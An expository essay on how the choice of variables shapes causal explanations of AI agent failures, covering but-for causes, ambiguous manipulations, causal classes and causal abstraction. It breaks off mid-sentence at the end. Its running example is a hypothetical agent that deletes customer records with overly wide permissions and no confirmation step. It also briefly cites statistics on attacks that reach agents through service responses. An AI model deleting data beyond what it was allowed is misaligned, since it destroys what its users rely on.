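# How the choice of variables shapes causal explanations of AI agent failures

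## Causes, variables and interventions

An AI agent is a computer system, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task over many steps by using tools to do things like search files, run programs, send messages and edit databases. When an agent fails, an investigator might conclude that the language model failed to follow an instruction, that the instruction was unclear, or that an administrator had given the agent more access than it needed. Each of these explanations refers to a *variable*, a feature of the situation that could have had a different value. Two investigators who start from different variables can agree on all the facts of a failure and still report different causes.

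Whether that is a problem depends on what a cause is. The most useful account for this purpose is the theory of causal models. Its mathematics goes back to the biologist Sewall Wright in the 1920s, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl and others later developed the theory into a general treatment of cause and effect. A small invented example shows how it works.

### The deleted records

A company uses an agent to tidy its storage, and one night the agent deletes the customer records. Suppose that three things decide whether this happens. Let M be 1 if the language model chooses deletion and 0 if it does not. Let P be 1 if the agent's permissions are wide enough to reach the records and 0 if they are narrow. Let C be 1 if a person has to confirm the deletion first (assume that this person would refuse) and 0 if nobody has to. Finally, D is 1 if the agent deletes the records. Then:

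D = M × P × (1 − C)

The product is 1 only when M = 1, P = 1 and C = 0, and those were the values that night.

The four variables and the equation make up a *causal model*, which is a set of variables with equations for how each depends on the others. *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2011) compares the equals sign to an assignment in a programming language, where the right-hand side determines the left but not the reverse. For example, restoring the records from a backup does not narrow anyone's permissions.

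An *intervention* sets a variable to a value from outside the model. It replaces the variable's own equation with that value and leaves the other equations unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates this with a gas grill. Normally the gas and the igniter determine the flame, but a cook could pour in kerosene and light it with a match. The new flame would then affect how the meat cooks, but not the position of the gas knob.

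This also distinguishes intervening from observing. Suppose a vague instruction led the language model to choose deletion. If an engineer reads that the model did not choose deletion on another night, they can guess that the instruction was clearer that time. But if they override the choice by setting M to 0, the instruction stays as vague as it was, and they learn nothing about it.

*Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* (Dong, 2022) gives three conditions for an ideal intervention on a variable: it overrides the variable's usual causes, it affects the outcome only through that variable, and it is independent of the outcome's other causes. Many changes to a working system don't meet all three. Suppose the company switches to a more cautious language model, which the vendor ships with confirmation turned on. Deletions stop, but the switch changed both M and C, so nobody can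 tell which change stopped them. Or suppose the company tries the cautious model only in departments where permissions were already narrow. Comparing those departments with the others then can't separate the effect of M from the effect of P.

A *but-for cause* is something without which the failure would not have happened. To test whether a variable is one, we intervene to change it, hold the others at their actual values, and see whether D changes.

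| | M | P | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The language model does not choose deletion | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Permissions are narrow | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Somebody has to confirm | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The model's choice, the wide permissions and the missing confirmation are all but-for causes. Halpern and Hitchcock give an example with the same structure, a forest fire that needs both a lightning strike and an arsonist's match. The equation does not rank the causes, because all three enter it in the same way.

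The but-for test is known to fail when two events are each enough to cause the outcome. If two agents each sent a delete command, and either command was enough, then neither command would be a but-for cause, because the deletion would have happened without it. Formal definitions of actual cause exist largely to handle such cases.

An *actual cause* produced one particular failure, such as the loss of these records on this night. A *general cause* tends to produce a kind of failure across many cases. Wide permissions may well be a general cause of data loss, but they would have played no part in this loss if a disk had burned out before the agent did anything. A one-off misreading of a file name can be an actual cause without being a general one. The equations alone do not determine the actual cause because, as Halpern and Hitchcock point out, equations describe the results of possible interventions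 regardless of what happened. For example, D = M × P × (1 − C) also holds on nights when the records are safe.

### Two reviewers, two root causes

Suppose a security reviewer fills in a form whose only field about the agent is for its permissions. She records P and D, her causal model is D = P, and she reports wide permissions as the root cause. A second reviewer, who studies the behaviour of language models, records only M and D. His causal model is D = M, and he reports the model's choice as the root cause.

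Both equations are correct for that night. Every causal model leaves some variables out. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the convention is to assume that these variables stay fixed at values that make the model's equations appropriate. The grill model, for example, assumes that oxygen is present. In the same way, the security reviewer holds the language model's choice fixed, and her colleague holds the permissions fixed. Her equation implies that narrow permissions would have saved the records, and his implies that a different choice by the language model would have saved them. The table supports both claims. She and her colleague would contradict each other only if one of them also claimed that the other's factor made no difference.

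Halpern and Hitchcock give the example of a traffic accident that different experts explain differently. A traffic engineer blames the design of the road, an educator the driver's poor training, a sociologist the pub near the highway, and a psychologist the driver's recent breakup. They find each answer reasonable. In their view, the choice of variables is to some extent subjective, but once the variables are chosen, the world determines which equations are correct.

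The phrase "the root cause" makes the two reports seem to conflict. A *root cause* is the cause that investigators name as the one to fix, and the but-for test does not determine which cause that is. NASA requires mishap investigators to identify a proximate cause, root causes and contributing factors. The physics laboratory Fermilab separates "apparent" causes, the most probable or reasonable ones that corrective action can fix, from "contributing" causes, which did not start the problem but without which it could not have occurred or would have been less severe. So a contributing cause can pass the but-for test too. The philosopher R. G. Collingwood, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robin George Collingwood* (2006), thought that practical sciences such as medicine and engineering use "cause" in their own sense, to mean whatever people can produce or prevent in order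 to produce or prevent the effect. In this sense, what counts as a cause depends on who is trying to prevent the effect. An administrator, for example, can narrow P quickly but can do little about M.

Expectations also affect what people call a cause. Halpern and Hitchcock cite an experiment by Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser about a department that allowed assistants to take pens but forbade professors to. People were more likely to name a professor's taking a pen as the cause of what followed than an assistant's, although the cases were otherwise similar. Similarly, a company whose rules require confirmation will probably look at C first, while a company whose agents all run without confirmation may not think of it.

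### Leaving out, merging, splitting

Both reviewers' explanations are true but incomplete, because each leaves out some causes. *Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl, 2005) treats deciding what to leave in the background as an ordinary part of building a model. But a model with few variables can mislead when it is used beyond the incident it was built to explain. Read as a general law, D = P predicts a deletion whenever permissions are wide, which is false on nights when the language model chooses another action. Comparing data from many teams can also mislead. If teams in a hurry tend both to grant wide permissions and to turn off confirmation, a reviewer who compares only P with D will attribute to wide permissions some of the effect of missing confirmation.

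Leaving out a variable can even lead to a wrong answer about what caused a single event. In an example that Halpern and Hitchcock discuss, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first. Under their preliminary definition of actual cause, both throws count as causes if the causal model has variables only for the two throws and the bottle. If the model also has variables for whose rock hits, only Suzy's throw counts as a cause.

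A different risk comes from merging several variables into one, which can make the explanation false or undefined. This does not always happen. Let S be 1 if at least one safeguard is in place, either narrow permissions or a confirmation, and 0 otherwise. Then D = M × (1 − S). There are three ways for S to be 1, and all of them save the records, so the merge loses only the detail of which safeguards are in place.

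A dashboard might instead show N = P + C, the number of the two settings, wide permissions and confirmation, that are switched on. N was 1 on the night of the deletion, but it is also 1 when permissions are narrow and somebody has to confirm, and then the records survive. So even with M at 1, we can't tell what setting N to 1 would do to the records until somebody says which setting to switch on. A reviewer might still notice that companies with N = 2 lose fewer records than companies with N = 1 and recommend switching more settings on. A company at N = 0 that followed this advice by widening its permissions would put its records in danger.

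Casini, Moneta and Capasso (2021), in *Variable Definition and Independent Components*, call a variable like N ill-defined. Their example is total cholesterol, the sum of a harmful kind and a protective kind. They show that standard algorithms for inferring causes from data can wrongly identify such a variable's effects as its causes. They also stress that a variable is ill-defined only relative to a set of variables. Dong makes a similar point about interventions, which can be well-defined for one outcome and not for another. If every setting that is switched on adds a line to a configuration file, N is well-defined as a cause of the file's length but not as a cause of D.

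Splitting a variable usually adds information, but it can also hide a cause. Suppose the administrator had granted wide access twice, once to the agent's own account and once to a shared account that the agent could also use. P could then be split into two variables, one for each grant. Both grants were in place that night, and either was enough to give the agent wide access. Removing only one would not have prevented the deletion, so neither is a but-for cause, even though P was one. A reviewer who tests the two variables only one at a time may wrongly conclude that access had nothing to do with the deletion.

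The variables must also be logically independent. Halpern and Hitchcock imagine one variable for Martha saying "hello" and another for her saying it loudly. Nobody can set the first to 0 and the second to 1. An investigator who treats "the agent deleted something" and "the agent deleted the customer records" as two variables has the same problem, because the model then allows an impossible intervention in which the agent deletes the customer records without deleting anything.

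### Where the variables come from

Investigators seldom choose variables from scratch, and often an expert has already named them. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, describe a common procedure in which investigators collect finished runs, have a person or a language model read them, and give each failure a label from a list. One such project, HORIZON, applied seven categories to more than 3,100 runs. Another, MAST, derived 14 kinds of failure from 150 runs. Its developers reported that verification failures "appear frequently even in successful runs", which makes it harder to treat that label as the cause of a failure. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that labelling a finished run cannot distinguish what caused the failure from what occurred alongside it.

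In one collection of attacks on agents, 84.9% of the successful attacks reached the agent through responses from services. But 84.6% of the labelled pairs of tasks delivered the attack that way, so the 84.9% figure mostly reflects how the collection was put together rather than where agents are weak.

Algorithms can also produce variables by extracting patterns from data or from the activity inside a neural network. People name these patterns afterwards, if at all. For example, an algorithm might find a pattern in the company's language model that is strong just before deletions. Someone might then call the pattern "eagerness to tidy", but that interpretation could be wrong.

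The third source, the format of the log, is the easiest to overlook. An agent's log is a list of steps, so the steps become the candidate causes. Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SIRCA*, use feedback from users to locate root causes within a logged run, without running the agent again. In *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), Jaineet Shah treats the run as a causal model, has the agent redo one step, and measures how the distribution of outcomes changes. Both methods look for the cause inside the run. Suppose the company's log records the delete command at step 14, but the administrator granted the wide permissions three months earlier, in a different system. A method that can only choose among steps cannot identify P, even if it is right about step 14. Halpern and Hitchcock, in *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013), call the choice of variables the "language" of the discussion, in which "new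 events cannot be created on the fly".

### Is one of them wrong?

The two reviewers use different sets of variables and arrive at different root causes, but neither is wrong. In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl accept that one thing can cause another in one causal model but not in a closely related one, and they call this "a feature of our model, not a bug". In their view, it rightly shifts the argument to whose model better represents what people want to reason about. They add that the choice of model depends in part on what it is for.

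No purpose makes N a usable cause of the deletion, and some disagreements that look like differences of emphasis are about the facts. Suppose the second reviewer says that narrow permissions would not have helped, because the language model would have found a password in some other file. Then he and the security reviewer predict different results from the same intervention, setting P to 0, and at most one of them can be right. If he grants that narrow permissions would have worked but still thinks the company should change the language model, they are arguing about cost, authority and what else each repair would prevent. In the invented case, we can tell from the equation which kind of dispute it is. Nobody has the full equation for a real agent, so we need evidence to tell which kind it is.

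## Coarse variables and ambiguous manipulations

The dashboard figure N was useless as a cause of the deletion because two configurations of the agent both give N = 1, and only one of them is dangerous. Total cholesterol has the same defect. *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (Spirtes and Scheines, 2004) describes hypothetical researchers who conclude from observation that high cholesterol causes heart disease, and who recommend low-cholesterol diets without distinguishing harmful LDL from protective HDL. These diets change LDL and HDL in different proportions, so experiments with different diets produce different results.

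Total cholesterol is a *coarse variable*, because it sums up several more detailed ones. An intervention on it is an *ambiguous manipulation* if people can carry it out in several detailed ways that have different effects. Suppose, with invented coefficients, that

risk = 2 × LDL − 3 × HDL

and that a doctor asks what happens if a patient's total cholesterol rises by 10. If the whole rise is in LDL, the risk goes up by 20. If it is all in HDL, the risk goes down by 30. An even split lowers the risk by 5. The doctor could also replace 10 units of LDL with 10 units of HDL, which would leave the total where it was and lower the risk by 50. So the effect of total cholesterol doesn't even have a sign until somebody says how the total is to change.

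Spirtes and Scheines make the point with probabilities. In their example, each type of cholesterol is either low or high, and total cholesterol is medium when one type is high and the other low. The table gives the probability of heart disease for each combination, and figures from another example they use for contrast.

| LDL | HDL | Total | Heart disease, example 1 | Heart disease, example 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
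| Low | Low | Low | 40% | 10% |
| High | Low | Medium | 80% | 30% |
| Low | High | Medium | 10% | 30% |
| High | High | High | 30% | 80% |

In example 1, setting the total to medium gives a patient either an 80% or a 10% chance of heart disease, and we can't tell which by observing people without intervening. With the frequencies that Spirtes and Scheines assume, about 48% of the whole population has heart disease, compared with about 61% of people whose total happens to be medium. The 61% is an average over two kinds of people, weighted by how common each kind is, so it would be a bad forecast for either intervention.

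Spirtes and Scheines consider four answers an analyst could give when asked what a medium total does. The analyst could give both figures, average them using a guess about how people will bring the change about, say "can't tell", or give one figure as if it were the only one. The last answer is misleading, and they point out that a randomised trial would produce it. Randomisation makes the groups of patients comparable, but the patients still get whatever diet or drug the trial uses, so the results don't show that another way of reaching the same total would have had the opposite effect.

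In example 2, both ways of reaching a medium total cholesterol give a 30% rate of heart disease, so the intervention has a definite effect on heart disease. It has no definite effect on a second disease in the same example, which 90% of people with high HDL get but only 20% of people with low HDL. Ambiguity can also corrupt inference from data. In example 1, an algorithm that assumes every manipulation is unambiguous concludes that changing total cholesterol has no effect on the second disease. This is false for anyone who changes the total by changing HDL. When the algorithm allows for ambiguity, it returns "can't tell".

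### When the effect is well defined

*A Unified Theory of Scale* (Huang, 2026) gives an exact condition for when changing an average has a well-defined effect. It studies data that agencies release by zone, such as average income by census tract. Each unit *i* in a zone has a weight *w*ᵢ, a cause *X*ᵢ and an outcome *Y*ᵢ. The outcome depends linearly on the unit's own cause, with effect βᵢ, and on no other unit's cause. An intervention on the average of *X* is well defined if every permitted way of reaching a given average of *X* produces the same average of *Y*.

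Let *s*ᵢ be the amount by which an intervention changes unit *i*, and suppose that people may also combine permitted changes or scale them up and down. Huang proves that the intervention is well defined exactly when there is a single number *b* such that

Σ *w*ᵢβᵢ*s*ᵢ = *b* Σ *w*ᵢ*s*ᵢ

for every permitted set of changes. The number *b* is then the effect of the average. If people may change the units in any way they like, they may change one unit alone. For that unit the condition becomes βᵢ = *b*, and since this holds for each unit in turn, all the detailed effects have to be equal. If people may only shift every unit by the same amount, the condition always holds, and *b* is the weighted average of the detailed effects.

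Cholesterol fits this if we treat LDL and HDL as two units of equal weight, with effects of 2 and −3 on risk. Because these effects differ, the effect of total cholesterol is undefined when diets are unrestricted. If diets always raise LDL and HDL equally, raising the total by 1 changes the risk by −0.5, the average of 2 and −3. The condition also covers a clinic whose only diet raises LDL by 4 for every 1 of HDL. Raising the total by 5 there changes the risk by 8 − 3 = 5, or +1 for each increase of 1. Doctors using these two diets would disagree about whether raising total cholesterol is harmful, and each would be right about the diet they prescribe.

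The theorem assumes linear effects, and the equation for the deleted records is not linear. The definition of "well defined" still applies, however, and under it S, which indicates whether at least one safeguard is in place, is well defined, while N is not.

Huang also shows that an analyst who looks only for correlations can get very different results by choosing different coarse variables. In one simulation, two quantities measured across 400 small areas have a correlation of +0.35. When Huang groups these areas into 20 connected zones, the correlation between the zone averages ranges from −0.95 to +1.00, depending on the grouping.

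### Totals in real data

Researchers who can't run an experiment often use an *instrumental variable*, which affects the outcome only by changing the treatment. A famous study of schooling and wages used people's quarter of birth as the instrument. But "years of schooling" is a total, and a year of kindergarten may not affect wages the way a year of high school does.

*Lost in Aggregation* (Tsao, Muandet and colleagues, 2026) shows that when the treatment is a sum of components with linear effects, an instrumental-variable estimate is an average of the components' effects, weighted by how strongly the instrument moves each component. Suppose that each unit of LDL has an effect of +2 and each unit of HDL has an effect of −3. If a change in food prices raises LDL by 4 and HDL by 1, using it as an instrument gives an effect of (8 − 3)/5, or +1, per unit of total cholesterol. A different price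 change that raises LDL by 2 and HDL by 3 gives (4 − 9)/5, or −1. More data would not make the two estimates agree, because each is correct for its own mixture of LDL and HDL.

Tsao and colleagues identify two main situations in which the estimate equals the effect of the planned intervention. In one, the components' effects are proportional to their weights in the total, so the mixture doesn't matter. In the other, the intervention moves the components in the same proportions as the instrument did. They call this second situation contrived, and arranging it would take luck or detailed knowledge. Otherwise, the gap between the estimate and the true effect has no upper limit. In one of their simulations, the components have effects of 1 and 2, and the instrument moves both equally, so the estimate is 1.5. The true effect of raising the total by 1 ranges from 0 to 4, depending on how the intervention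 divides the change. An analyst who sees only the total can't rule the problem out, because under the paper's assumptions the data look the same as if the instrument affected the outcome directly.

Janzing and Garrido Mejia (2022, *Phenomenological Causality*) believe that everyday causal talk is often about variables whose effects depend heavily on how someone changes them. For example, a city can reduce traffic on a road by setting a strict speed limit, which may send drivers onto other roads, or by adding public transport, which would not. A household can use less electricity this evening by not running the dishwasher, but whether it uses more later depends on whether the residents wash the dishes by hand or run the machine later. "Clearer instructions" to an AI agent may well be a variable of this kind, since a company can clarify an instruction by adding a rule, an example or a definition.

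In an example from Janzing and Garrido Mejia, even the direction of causation depends on the available actions. Suppose X₁ causes Y₁ and Y₂ causes X₂, and we average the two X variables and the two Y variables. Someone who can act only on X₁ and Y₁ will find that the X average influences the Y average, but not the reverse. Someone who can act only on X₂ and Y₂ will find that the Y average influences the X average instead. They conclude that the direction is not a property of the system alone, and propose starting from elementary actions and defining the causal direction by what those actions change.

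That conclusion applies only to the averages. The four detailed variables have definite causal directions throughout, and both people would agree on those directions if they could see the variables. In real cases, people often can't see the detailed variables, or nobody has worked out what they are.

### Saying how the change is made

One remedy is to keep the coarse variable and state how people will intervene on it. Rischel and Weichwald (2021), in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, require this of anyone who replaces a detailed causal model with a simpler one. They use an *intervention kernel*, which assigns to each value of a coarse variable a probability distribution over detailed interventions. In the cholesterol example, a kernel might map "raise the total by 10" to raising LDL by 8 and HDL by 2, which gives an effect of 16 − 6, or +10.

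A kernel can also describe a mixture of practices. Suppose that half of all doctors raise the total by raising only LDL and the other half by raising only HDL. The average risk falls by 5, as it does with the even diet. But the even diet lowers every patient's risk by 5, whereas the mixture raises the risk by 20 for half of the patients and lowers it by 30 for the rest. The average might be enough for a health ministry that counts total cases, but a patient would want to know which method their doctor uses.

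A kernel assigns probabilities to detailed interventions because some of them are far-fetched. In principle, someone could raise the temperature of a room by giving a single molecule an extremely high velocity. A kernel can give this intervention zero probability and spread the probability over things people do, such as changing the air conditioner settings. Tsao and colleagues use the same kind of distribution. They hold that every causal claim about a total presupposes one, though people usually leave it implicit.

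This remedy narrows the claim. A result for one diet, or one mixture of diets, can no longer be relied on when doctors change what they prescribe. Similarly, a report that "reducing the agent's access" would have saved the records should specify which access, since removing only one of the two overlapping grants would not have been enough.

### Grouping states by what they do

The other remedy is to replace the coarse variable with a better one. In *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems*, Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2016) put two detailed states in the same *causal class* if setting the system to one gives each outcome the same probability as setting it to the other. A variable that records only the class is well defined, because every way of setting it to a given value has the same effect. They describe this grouping as the coarsest one that keeps all the causal information.

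In example 1 of the table, the four combinations of LDL and HDL give four different chances of heart disease, so none of them can be merged. Total cholesterol wrongly merges the 80% row with the 10% row. In example 2, the two middle rows can be merged, and the resulting classes are exactly low, medium and high total cholesterol. If the other disease matters too, the middle rows must be separated again, because only one of them has high HDL. The classes therefore depend on which outcomes the investigator cares about.

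The same procedure works on the deleted records. It groups the three combinations of permissions and confirmation that save the records. The resulting variable is S, and the procedure could never produce N.

Chalupka and colleagues want to find such variables without relying on experts to name them. Their algorithm uses experimental data to estimate the probability of each output for each input, and groups inputs with similar effects into classes. It then trains a classifier to assign new inputs to these classes. They tested it on a simulated experiment in which 100 neurons respond to 10,000 images. A horizontal bar in an image makes some of the neurons fire in a joint pulse with probability 0.8, and a vertical bar makes the same neurons fire in a rhythm with the same probability. The remaining neurons often fire in a rhythm unrelated to the images. The algorithm recovered the right classes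 (horizontal bar, vertical bar, both and neither), whereas sorting the recordings by appearance would have split them by the unrelated rhythm.

Chalupka and colleagues acknowledge that this test favored their algorithm, because they already knew which features mattered and could choose an ideal set of images. Such an algorithm also needs experiments. Passive observation can only group inputs that go with the same outputs, and some of the differences between these groups may come from a hidden common cause. Chalupka and colleagues prove that, in general, merging these observational groups gives the causal classes. A researcher can therefore form the groups first and then run far fewer experiments to find out which ones to merge. But even a learned variable depends on human choices, because people still decide what to measure and which outcomes count.

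### Which variables are good ones

A well-defined variable can still explain nothing. With the invented formula, the causal classes are the values of 2 × LDL − 3 × HDL, which is the risk itself. Telling a patient that their risk is high because this number is high does not tell them what to change.

The philosopher James Woodward's *interventionist* theory holds, roughly, that X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y. One of his criteria for choosing variables, as Dong explains, is that interventions on the variable should be well defined with respect to the outcome. The statistician Paul Holland held a stricter view, that only treatments can be causes, meaning things like drugs and diets that somebody could assign in an experiment. Attributes such as obesity don't qualify, because nobody can change them without changing other things about the person. By this standard, an agent's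 permissions could be a cause, but a trait such as "self-preservation" probably couldn't. Dong prefers to ask whether a variable is suitable to use as a cause in a particular study.

McDonald's *The Proportionality of Common Sense Causal Claims* divides the criteria for choosing variables into those that apply to a variable on its own and those that concern its relation to other variables. One criterion of the first kind is that a variable's values should exclude one another. The second kind includes stability and *proportionality*. A causal relation is stable if it persists when background conditions change. It is proportional if changes in the cause correspond to changes in the effect and the description contains no irrelevant detail.

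Most of the argument has been about proportionality and an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, in which a pigeon pecks at all red things and nothing else. When the pigeon pecks at something scarlet, "because it was red" seems a better explanation than "because it was scarlet". According to proportionality, this is because the scarlet explanation wrongly suggests that the pigeon would have ignored something crimson.

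Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, argues that the proportionality criterion doesn't do this job. A variable whose only values are scarlet and cyan is as proportional as one whose values are red and not red, because every change in it goes with a change in the pecking. If the values must also cover every circumstance that would cause the pecking, and the pigeon pecks when tickled or offered food as well, then the best variable is one whose value is 1 when the pigeon sees red, is tickled or is offered food. By the same reasoning, the best explanation of almost any event would be that one of the possible causes of such events had occurred. A reviewer of the deleted records could report that "a condition sufficient for data loss was present", which covers both wide permissions and a burned-out disk.

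Franklin-Hall thinks that adding stability doesn't solve the problem either. In her view, the problem arises because the theory requires only that a variable be able to take two values. She thinks interventionists need more substantive restrictions on variables, and that every causal theory of explanation faces some version of this problem.

Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, replies that interventionists can already answer this, because on their theory the purpose of an explanation is to identify interventions that would have changed the outcome. "It was red" identifies the colour as the thing to change. "It was red, or somebody tickled the pigeon, or somebody fed it" is true but leaves open which of these to change. Blanchard limits this to explanations of single events. If the question is why pigeons peck in general, he finds the long list appropriate.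 This fits the difference between actual and general causes. A catalogue of everything that can destroy customer records helps a company plan its defences, but it doesn't explain what happened on a particular night.

McDonald responds by requiring a variable's values to be exhaustive as well as exclusive, relative to a background of possibilities. If what the pigeon sees could have been any colour, a variable with only the values scarlet and cyan is not exhaustive and is ruled out. If the pigeon sees a paint chip from a factory that makes only those two colours, the variable is allowed, and "because it was scarlet" is a good explanation. Exclusivity rules out the long list. Somebody could tickle the pigeon while it is looking at something red, so colour and tickling need separate variables.

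Both replies seem persuasive for the pigeon, but they rely on something outside the causal model, either the purpose of the explanation or the range of possible alternatives. These are partly matters of fact, such as which colours a factory makes, but in an incident review people may dispute them. An administrator who never considered running the agent without access to customer data will leave that value out of the variable, which will then seem complete to the administrator but not to a security reviewer.

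### Whether causes are relative to variables

Suppose a diet raises LDL by 3 and HDL by 2. By the invented formula, the risk changes by 6 − 6 = 0. A model that contains only the diet and the risk will show no causal relation between them. A model that also contains LDL and HDL will show the diet affecting the risk by two routes that cancel. If a doctor held HDL fixed, the risk would rise by 6. Is the diet a cause of heart disease?

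Woodward originally defined causes relative to a set of variables, so the answer would be no for the small set and yes for the large one. The philosopher Michael Strevens objected that this made causation depend on how people choose to represent the world. Woodward then clarified that X is a cause of Y, without qualification, if X correctly appears as a cause in at least one set of variables, known or unknown. On that view the diet is a cause, even if nobody has heard of LDL. Only *direct* causation remains relative to the chosen variables, so an agent's vague instruction is a direct cause of the deletion if the causal model omits the language model's choice, and an indirect cause if it includes that choice.

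*Variable relativity of causation is good* (2022) defends the relative definition. It argues that dropping the relativity works against the aim of interventionism, which is to provide causal concepts that help people manipulate things. The theory would then have two notions of an unmediated cause, and one could apply where the other didn't, even though the difference wouldn't affect what anyone can manipulate within a given set of variables. A doctor who can prescribe the diet but can't control HDL separately has no use for knowing that the diet is a cause without qualification, because prescribing it will not change the patient's risk.

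In this example, both sides would predict no change from the diet alone and a rise of 6 if somebody holds HDL fixed. They disagree about which of these facts the word "cause" should describe.

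## When a simpler causal model is faithful to a detailed one

Grouping states by their effects can repair a single variable, but explaining a failure usually involves several variables and the equations that connect them. We therefore also need to know when a whole causal model fairly simplifies a more detailed one. The simpler model is a *causal abstraction* of the detailed one when interventions on the two give matching results.

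### Two routes to the same result

Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, define this relation with two maps. The map τ (tau) turns each state of the detailed model into a state of the simpler one. The map ω (omega) turns each intervention on the detailed model into an intervention on the simpler one. Write L(i) for the probabilities of the detailed states after intervention i, and H(j) for the probabilities of the simpler states after intervention j. The simpler model is an *exact transformation* of the detailed one if

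τ(L(i)) = H(ω(i))

for every i on a stated list of allowed interventions. An investigator can intervene on the detailed model and translate the result, or translate the intervention and carry it out in the simpler model. Both routes have to give the same answer.

For the deleted records, the detailed equation is D = M × P × (1 − C). The simpler one is D = M × (1 − S), where S is 1 if at least one safeguard is in place. Suppose the administrator narrows the permissions, which sets P to 0. In the detailed model D becomes 0, and τ gives S = 1. Alternatively, ω translates the change into setting S to 1, and the simpler equation gives D = M × 0 = 0, which is the same result.

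The simpler and detailed models can't always agree on the effect of setting N, the number of settings that are switched on, because the two ways of setting N to 1 have different effects on D. Total cholesterol has the same problem. Rubenstein and colleagues suggest that ambiguous manipulations arise from inexact transformations like these.

The list of allowed interventions is part of the definition because some detailed interventions have no counterpart in the simpler model. Suppose permissions and confirmation vary from night to night, and somebody widens the permissions without changing the confirmation setting. S is then 0 on nights without confirmation and 1 on the others. This intervention neither sets S to a single value nor leaves the system alone, so the model with S is exact only if the list omits it.

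Rubenstein and colleagues prove a similar result for averages. Suppose that several causes have linear effects on several outcomes, and that every cause has the same total effect. Then a model of the average cause and the average outcome is an exact transformation of the detailed model, provided that people only intervene by setting all the causes or all the outcomes at once. The transformation would no longer be exact if other interventions were allowed.

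The list also records what people can do. In another of their examples, a room has two light bulbs and a switch that nobody can reach, so the allowed interventions are removing either bulb or both. A person who has removed one bulb can then remove the other, and ω must preserve such sequences. Otherwise the simpler model could imply that a person has to undo one step before taking the next.

### Stricter definitions

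Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, object that this definition is too permissive. If the list contains only "do nothing", and only one starting situation has any probability, then any two causal models are exact transformations of each other, however unrelated they are. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) states more generally that a shorter list means a weaker connection between the models.

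A badly chosen ω can also hide a difference between two causal models. For example, a switch controls a lamp in one model, and the switch and lamp are unconnected in another. If the only interventions allowed are setting the switch in the first model and setting the switch and lamp together to the same value in the second, the results always match. Beckers and Halpern use an example with the same structure to show that each model can count as a transformation of the other.

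Their remedy is to derive ω from τ. A detailed intervention counts as a particular simpler intervention if the detailed states that satisfy it translate into exactly the simpler states that satisfy the simpler one. They also compare the models case by case and not only in their probabilities. Let a *context* u be a setting of everything that a model takes as given from outside, and let σ translate detailed contexts into simpler ones. The simpler model is a *τ-abstraction* if every simpler state is the translation of some detailed state, its list of interventions contains exactly the translations of the detailed list, and

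τ(L(u, i)) = H(σ(u), ω(i))

for every context u and every allowed intervention i.

In a *strong* τ-abstraction, the list must include every detailed intervention that ω can translate. Call this set I, and let J be the set of all interventions on the simpler model. Then ω(I) must equal J, so that every simpler intervention has a detailed counterpart. The equation above must also hold for everything in I, so that no translatable intervention gives a mismatch.

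The model with S is a τ-abstraction for a suitable list of interventions, but not a strong one. Under the rule for ω, widening the permissions alone counts as doing nothing, since S could still be either 0 or 1. But on a night with narrow permissions and no confirmation, widening them changes S from 1 to 0. Beckers and Halpern describe the same problem for an object whose speed, height and mass determine its kinetic and potential energy. Changing only the mass counts as doing nothing, because any pair of energies could still result from some speed and height. Yet if the object is moving and above the ground, changing its mass changes both energies.

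A model also fails to be strong if its variables are not logically independent. In another of Beckers and Halpern's examples, one variable counts the black pixels in the upper half of a grid and another counts those in the left half. The halves overlap, so some pairs of values are impossible.

A *constructive* τ-abstraction is a strong one in which each simpler variable sums up its own separate group of detailed variables. In symbols, the detailed variables fall into groups Z₁, …, Zₙ₊₁, and

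τ(z₁, …, zₙ₊₁) = (τ₁(z₁), …, τₙ(zₙ)),

so τ ignores the last group. For example, Beckers and Halpern imagine 99 voters in three groups of 33. The simpler model replaces the individual votes with three group totals, and the final count with the name of the winner. They expected this kind of abstraction to be the most common in practice, and conjectured that strong abstractions are always constructive under a few minor technical conditions. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) gives examples of strong abstractions that are not.

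*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) shows that any grouping of this kind can be made by some combination of leaving out variables, merging variables and merging values. To get S, we merge P and C into one variable with four values, then merge the three values for which the records are saved.

### A circuit with a decoy

Suppose a small circuit inside the agent determines whether it deletes the records. The circuit contains two units, h and k, which each take the value max(0, P − C). This value is 1 if permissions are wide and nobody has to confirm, and 0 otherwise. The agent deletes the records if M + h is greater than 1.5. Unit k only writes a warning to the log.

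Two analysts propose the same simpler model, in which E is 1 if the records are exposed and D = M × E. One thinks that h stands for E, and the other thinks that k does. Both analysts get E and D right for all eight combinations of M, P and C. The table shows what happens if somebody intervenes on the night of the deletion, when M = 1, P = 1 and C = 0.

| Intervention | D in the circuit | Prediction if h stands for E | Prediction if k stands for E |
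|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Set h to 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Set k to 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The simpler model is a constructive abstraction if it uses h and ignores k. If it uses k instead, it misidentifies the cause, and an engineer who relied on it would switch off the warning and still lose the records. Observing the circuit for longer would not reveal the mistake, because h and k always match unless someone intervenes.

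### Measuring the error

Simple models of real systems are seldom exact. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) discusses a climate model that Chalupka and colleagues learned from maps of wind and sea temperature over the Pacific. The learning algorithm found a temperature state that corresponded to what experts already called El Niño, but the model only approximated the effects of wind on temperature.

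To measure the error, Beckers and colleagues follow both routes for every allowed intervention and context, and take the largest distance between the results:

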